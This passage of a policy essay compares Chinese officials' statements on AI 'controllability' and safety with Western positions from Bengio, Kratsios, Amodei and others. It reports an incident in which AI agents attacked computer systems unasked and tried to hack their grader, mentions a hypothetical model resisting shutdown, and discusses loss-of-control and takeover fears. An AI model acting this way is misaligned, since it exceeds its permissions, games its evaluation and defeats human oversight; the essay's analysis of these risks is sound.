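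TC260's Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications, from May 2026, cover human control in more detail. Jiang and Shi (2026), in *China promotes human-centered AI governance*, report that the guidelines call for "human judgment, supervision, intervention and correction" at key stages, ask for emergency procedures, and warn against letting AI replace too much human decision-making. Applied to the bank's payment agent, this would let staff refuse a payment, halt the agent and correct the mistake. That is a much better answer to "by what means?" than monitoring and tracing. But the guidelines are described in their own text as a "reference technical document", so they too are voluntary.

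China has some binding rules on AI and is preparing more. An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026 with its first article on AI safety and development, which calls for stronger monitoring and assessment of risks, as the legal scholar Zhang Linghan explains in *构建多方协同治理格局 合力共筑网络安全屏障*. The Chinese industry bulletin *网信产业动态周报* (2026) reports that the national standards authority began work on a mandatory standard for AI agents in July 2026, and that the state planning agency promised to speed up the drafting of a general AI law. That law, which could best give effect to Ma's sentence at Tsinghua, was still being drafted more than a year after he spoke.

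Courts have begun to define who is responsible when AI causes harm. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, describes guidance from the Supreme People's Court on generative AI software. A victim must show that the provider was at fault, not only that harm occurred. However, according to the official commentary, the more autonomous a system is, the more care its developers and providers owe relative to its users. This places the main burden on the people who build the system, as the Initiative did.

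The state is also likely to do much of the checking. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that Chinese authorities have started to build a benchmark, a standard set of tests, for the safety of AI models. The concerns behind it include data leaks and "hallucinations", false statements that a model presents as fact. A state test can be a real check on companies, but it is less useful to a foreign government that wants to know whether China applies the same standard to its own agencies.

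### Safety, security and *anquan*

*Anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", which makes all these documents harder to interpret. The Chinese text of the Initiative uses the word six times, and the official English translates it as "security" or "secure" every time. In the English version, AI development must therefore ensure "social security", which could be misread as a reference to pensions. The Chinese phrase means the security of society, which in official usage includes public order.

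Later translations tend to use "safety" rather than "security". The Initiative had asked for AI that is "secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable". The Chinese Consulate General in Düsseldorf's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), the plan that Ma presented in Shanghai, instead uses "safety, reliability, controllability, and fairness". TC260 uses "Safety" in the English title of its framework, but CADE's *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework* translates the same title with "Security". A 2025 set of commitments by Chinese AI companies translates the single word *anquan* as "Security and Safety", in the bilingual text that IT之家's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025) reproduces.

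The surrounding sentences are a better guide to the meaning than the English noun "safety". At the Security Council, "safety and controllability" introduced a passage about weapons and terrorists, which English speakers would mostly call security issues. In TC260's framework, the same Chinese word covers flaws in a model, attacks on it and the possible loss of control over it.

### Control of AI or control of what it says?

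"Controllable" (*kekong*, 可控) is similarly ambiguous. Critics of Chinese AI policy can fairly ask whether it means that people can correct and stop a model or that the model follows the Communist Party's line.

There is good evidence for the political meaning. In a Carnegie Endowment article, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) describe the party's focus on information content as "unwavering" in the 2025 version of TC260's framework. The amended Cybersecurity Law now requires cybersecurity work to uphold the party's leadership. Zhang Linghan takes this to mean that those who govern the internet should keep to the correct political direction and guide public opinion correctly. The May 2026 guidelines also warn of "cognitive misleading" in content that AI generates or recommends. That could mean protecting users from falsehoods, or from opinions that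 officials dislike.

Safety controls and political controls also use largely the same tools. A log that helps an engineer trace a faulty payment can also help the police trace a user who asked about a banned subject. A test before release can check whether a model obeys a command to stop, or whether it refuses to discuss Taiwan. Ma's phrase "monitored and traced" fits both uses, and he did not rule out the political one.

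Political control does not explain everything in these texts. The Initiative lists human control alongside explainability and predictability, which are engineering problems, and Ma used the phrase "human control" at the Security Council to talk about weapons. A government concerned only with censorship would have little reason to write nine pages on managing AI agents, or to worry about models that improve themselves. Sheehan and Singer themselves found growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, as well as attention to content. Political control and safety can even support each other, because a regulator that already tests models for forbidden speech has the staff and legal powers to test them for other things.

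This reply rebuts the claim that Chinese talk of control is only about censorship, but a company with limited time and money for testing may still put content first. The best evidence would be how Chinese regulators treat a model that avoids every sensitive subject but resists being switched off. If they kept it off the market, "controllable" would mean roughly what safety researchers hope it means.

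## Comparison with Western debate and with other Chinese officials

Western discussion of advanced AI is largely about frontier-model risk, the danger that the most capable general-purpose AI models will cause severe harm, through misuse or their own behaviour. Ma never uses the term, but several other speakers at the Security Council meeting he addressed on 24 September 2025 had strong and conflicting views on this risk.

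### The Security Council debate

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, briefed the Council before the governments spoke. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. According to the UN press summary *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, he said AI could surpass people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years, and that scientists "still do not know how to design AIs that will not harm people".

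Bengio described three dangers. A few companies, countries or individuals could gain too much power. Malicious users could get help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. AI could also end up operating "irreversibly outside of anyone's control", and he thought governments should plan for this even if the probability was small. He wanted more safety research, international red lines, and technology that would let countries check each other's compliance with an agreement, as they do with nuclear weapons.

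Ma agreed with more of this than his tone suggests. He too objected to concentrated power, wanted all countries to share the benefits of AI, and called for human control, though mainly of weapons. But Bengio presented control of the most advanced systems as an unsolved scientific problem, while Ma spoke as if governments only had to insist on it. Ma also proposed no way for governments to check on one another.

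David Lammy, Britain's Deputy Prime Minister, said that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was "on the horizon", a bolder forecast than any in Ma's speeches. But most of the dangers Lammy listed start with people: new chemical and biological weapons, disinformation, and military miscalculation or escalation. His answer was "resilience", meaning learning to use the tools and building them safely into society. Neither he nor Ma asked for a treaty, and although both mentioned terrorists, only Lammy indicated what malign actors might do with AI.

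Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, spoke directly after Ma. According to the United Nations transcript, he said the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to exert centralised control over AI. He also dismissed "so-called existential risk" as one of several ideological fixations that endanger progress.

Kratsios therefore contradicted Ma on the role of the UN and Bengio on the risk of catastrophe, about which Ma had said little. The two governments made rather similar offers to other countries. Kratsios promised allies and trade partners help in building "their own sovereign AI ecosystems" with American technology, and Ma promised developing countries 200 training programmes on AI and the digital economy.

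Fear of the worst outcomes didn't follow the usual alliances either. Russia's delegate warned that an AI race without matching work on safety could "pose an existential risk to humanity's future", though he doubted that the Security Council was the right place to discuss AI. Guterres went further than Ma by seeking a legally binding ban by 2026 on lethal weapons that operate without human control.

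### Western proposals in 2026

American policy changed considerably over the following year. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight at the end of September 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House has since given frontier model developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

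Three bills before Congress would create a regulator within the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require a company to obtain a licence before releasing such a model. None of the bills has become law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have already enacted rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

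The most detailed case for slowing down has come from inside the industry. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave two reasons. The first was that AI was already speeding up the development of its own successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and even tried to hack the system grading their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet.

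In November, Amodei outlined a law to deal with this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require risk assessments, outside testing, audits and "embedded evaluators", who are independent experts working inside a company with roughly the same access as its employees. It would also limit how fast AI could be used to improve AI. The government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He runs a company that would compete under any resulting rules, so the details of his proposal need close scrutiny, but this is not a reason to ignore the incidents he describes.

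Other Western researchers think this plan is too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then trying hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He expects making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so an agreement that includes China is probably necessary.

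### Where Ma differs from the Western proposals

| | Ma, 2025 | Bengio, 2025 | Kratsios, 2025 | Amodei, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which systems | AI in general, and autonomous weapons | The most advanced general-purpose AI | AI in general | Frontier models, especially those that help to build their successors |
| Harm feared | Unequal access, misuse, an arms race | Concentrated power, misuse, loss of control | Overregulation, political control, tyranny | Loss of control, cyberattacks, biological weapons, economic disruption |
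| Who must act | All states, with the UN at the centre | Governments and scientists, across borders | Nations, companies and citizens | Developers, then democracies, then other governments too |
| What to measure | Not stated | Whether AI is safe and states keep their agreements | Not stated | A model's risks, a company's conduct and the pace of progress |

The last row matters most in practice. If a company trained a model and found it unexpectedly good at hacking into power stations, under Amodei's plan the evaluators inside the company would see the test results, and the government could stop the next round of training. Under Ma's principles, people would have to control the model and keep it from criminals, but there would be no agreed way to check whether they had. The Initiative's risk-based management, which Ma left out, at least calls for testing.

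Ma and Amodei also disagree about chips. Amodei wants the United States to work with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", whereas Ma counts such controls among the harms that AI governance should remove. An agreement on Amodei's terms would therefore require China to slow down while accepting a continuing hardware disadvantage, and it is hard to see why Beijing would sign. Amodei would presumably reply that democracies can slow down only if they have a lead to give up. But if Lifland is right that the lead is too short, China's objection to export controls is a serious obstacle to safety as well as a trade complaint.

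Ma's framing has the clear advantage of including governments whose countries don't build frontier models. Amodei's three steps are mainly for the countries and companies that build them, and would give most of the governments at Ma's workshops little to do. Those governments will still have to deal with the models' effects. Bengio's position accommodates their concerns better than Amodei's, because he wants both safe development and shared benefits.

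### What other Chinese officials have said

Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, had given a blunter warning than Ma's in the same chamber. At the Council's first meeting on AI, on 18 July 2023, he said that ethical principles should keep the technology "from running away from us like a wild horse", according to the official record, the United Nations' *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023). SCMP's *China says AI should not become a ‘runaway horse’* words the phrase differently. He also said that people must be able to press a "pause button" at critical moments. Another English version, Zhang (2023), *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*, has "stop button". Zhang spoke in Chinese, so the difference probably comes from translation.

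Zhang was also more specific than Ma about who should act. He said leading technology companies should make clear who is responsible and avoid developing or using risky technologies that might have serious negative consequences. Ma made no equally direct demand of companies. Zhang's demand is closer to Amodei's view that a developer should hold a model back when something looks wrong.

Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, can speak more freely than a serving official. In Paris in February 2025, on a panel with Bengio, she said that most people in China thought about AI safety on two levels, the risks of applying AI and the risks of developing it. She added that China was closely following international discussion of the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that would match people at most intellectual work.

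Her third level of concern was rivalry between states, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025). She recalled telling the former US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, at a 2019 meeting in Beijing, that if countries used advanced AI against each other, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand". This turns Ma's complaint about American restrictions into a safety argument, since hostility between the two countries would make loss of control more likely. Ma could have made that argument in any of his 2025 speeches. Her remarks don't commit the government to anything, but they show that the idea was familiar in Chinese foreign-policy circles before he spoke at Tsinghua that May.

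President Xi Jinping called for measures "to forestall loss of control" in his Shanghai keynote on 17 July 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026). He said countries should keep refining these measures as AI advances, and he also called for systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He distinguished "inherent" risks from "secondary" ones, much as TC260's framework does. Ma had spoken generally of "risks and challenges" without making that distinction.

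Readers could easily read too much into the phrase. The Chinese word for loss of control, *shikong* (失控), is an everyday term also used for a skidding car, and Xi didn't say how AI might escape control or who would decide that it had. His first point was about openness and economic growth, and his second was about safety. He compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability", a more cheerful image than Zhang's.

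The foreign ministry officials who have taken over the subject from Ma build on that speech. Liu Bin repeated its four main points in Shanghai the next day. Sun Xiaobo repeated them in Xi'an in August, adding that AI safety had caused worldwide worry "this year" and that some models were reportedly able to attack critical infrastructure. Ma never made such a claim about what models can do, though Sun's remedy was still to prevent "abuses and malicious use".

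Foreign Minister Wang Yi puts more emphasis on cooperation with the United States than Ma does. On 23 October 2026, he told two American visitors that China and the United States had both the capability and the responsibility to develop and govern AI well together. He wanted the two countries to discuss rules that could apply globally and to keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Ma's speeches mostly refer to the United States without naming it, when he criticises hegemony and trade barriers. He had asked major countries to be responsible about military AI, but he hadn't singled out China and the United States as partners.

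Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, wrote about the dangers of AI at greater length than any of the diplomats, in a magazine published by China's internet regulator. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), he warned that hostile forces were using AI to spread political rumours, which he called a direct threat to China's "political, institutional and ideological security". He also described AI-assisted cyberattacks, foreign spies who use AI to collect data, and Chinese users who give sensitive information to foreign AI products. He called for a system to control these risks, including a platform to monitor them and give early warnings.

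Chen's list is much more specific than Ma's, but it is no closer to Bengio's worry about models that act against their operators' wishes. Nearly every danger on it comes from an enemy or a careless user. The list's first item also supports critics' suspicion that Chinese officials include control of political speech in "AI security".

### Audience, office and change over time

Ma said less about dangerous models than some of his colleagues. This could be because he was a diplomat who mostly addressed developing countries, or because he spoke before Xi's 2026 keynote.

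The capacity-building workshops are good evidence that audience and office shaped what officials said, because the setting stayed much the same while the year changed. Ma spoke at one in May 2025 and Liu at another in September 2026, two months after Xi's speech. According to Global Times, Liu warned that conflict would grow if "individual countries and a handful of enterprises" monopolised AI, which is very close to what Ma had told a similar audience. The newspaper quotes only part of Liu's speech, so he may have said more about safety, but the theme chosen for publication hadn't changed.

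Chen, a security minister, wrote for Chinese regulators about spies and cyberattacks. In the same month Liu, a diplomat, spoke to officials from 37 countries about monopoly and inequality. Their jobs and audiences can explain this difference, but a change in national policy can't explain it within a single month. Fu Ying's remarks also support this explanation, as does the concern about loss of control in TC260's 2025 framework. Ma could have raised loss of control too, but he left it to others.

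Sun's speech is the best evidence that something also changed. He works for the same ministry as Ma and was speaking at a development meeting attended by the UN, where one would expect the usual themes. But he raised the ability of models to attack infrastructure, and he dated the worldwide concern to 2026. Xi's keynote is weaker evidence, though he spoke at the same annual event Ma had addressed a year earlier. A president can announce new policy, which a vice minister usually can't, so their difference in rank could explain some of the difference in content.

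Wang's remarks fit both explanations. He was talking to Americans, so it made sense to stress joint responsibility. Relations had also changed. On 25 September 2026, during Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced that Xi and Trump had agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Xi said on the same visit that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity.

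Ma's audience and office therefore explain most of what he left out, and a shift in 2026 explains why his successors can now be somewhat more specific. Neither explanation fits Zhang's speech well. He was also a diplomat and addressed the same Council two years before Ma, but he said more about pausing AI and about the duties of companies. This may be because China issued the Initiative three months after Zhang spoke, so he had to describe the danger in his own words. By the time Ma spoke, there was an approved text that covers human control in a single clause, and he follows it closely on most other subjects.
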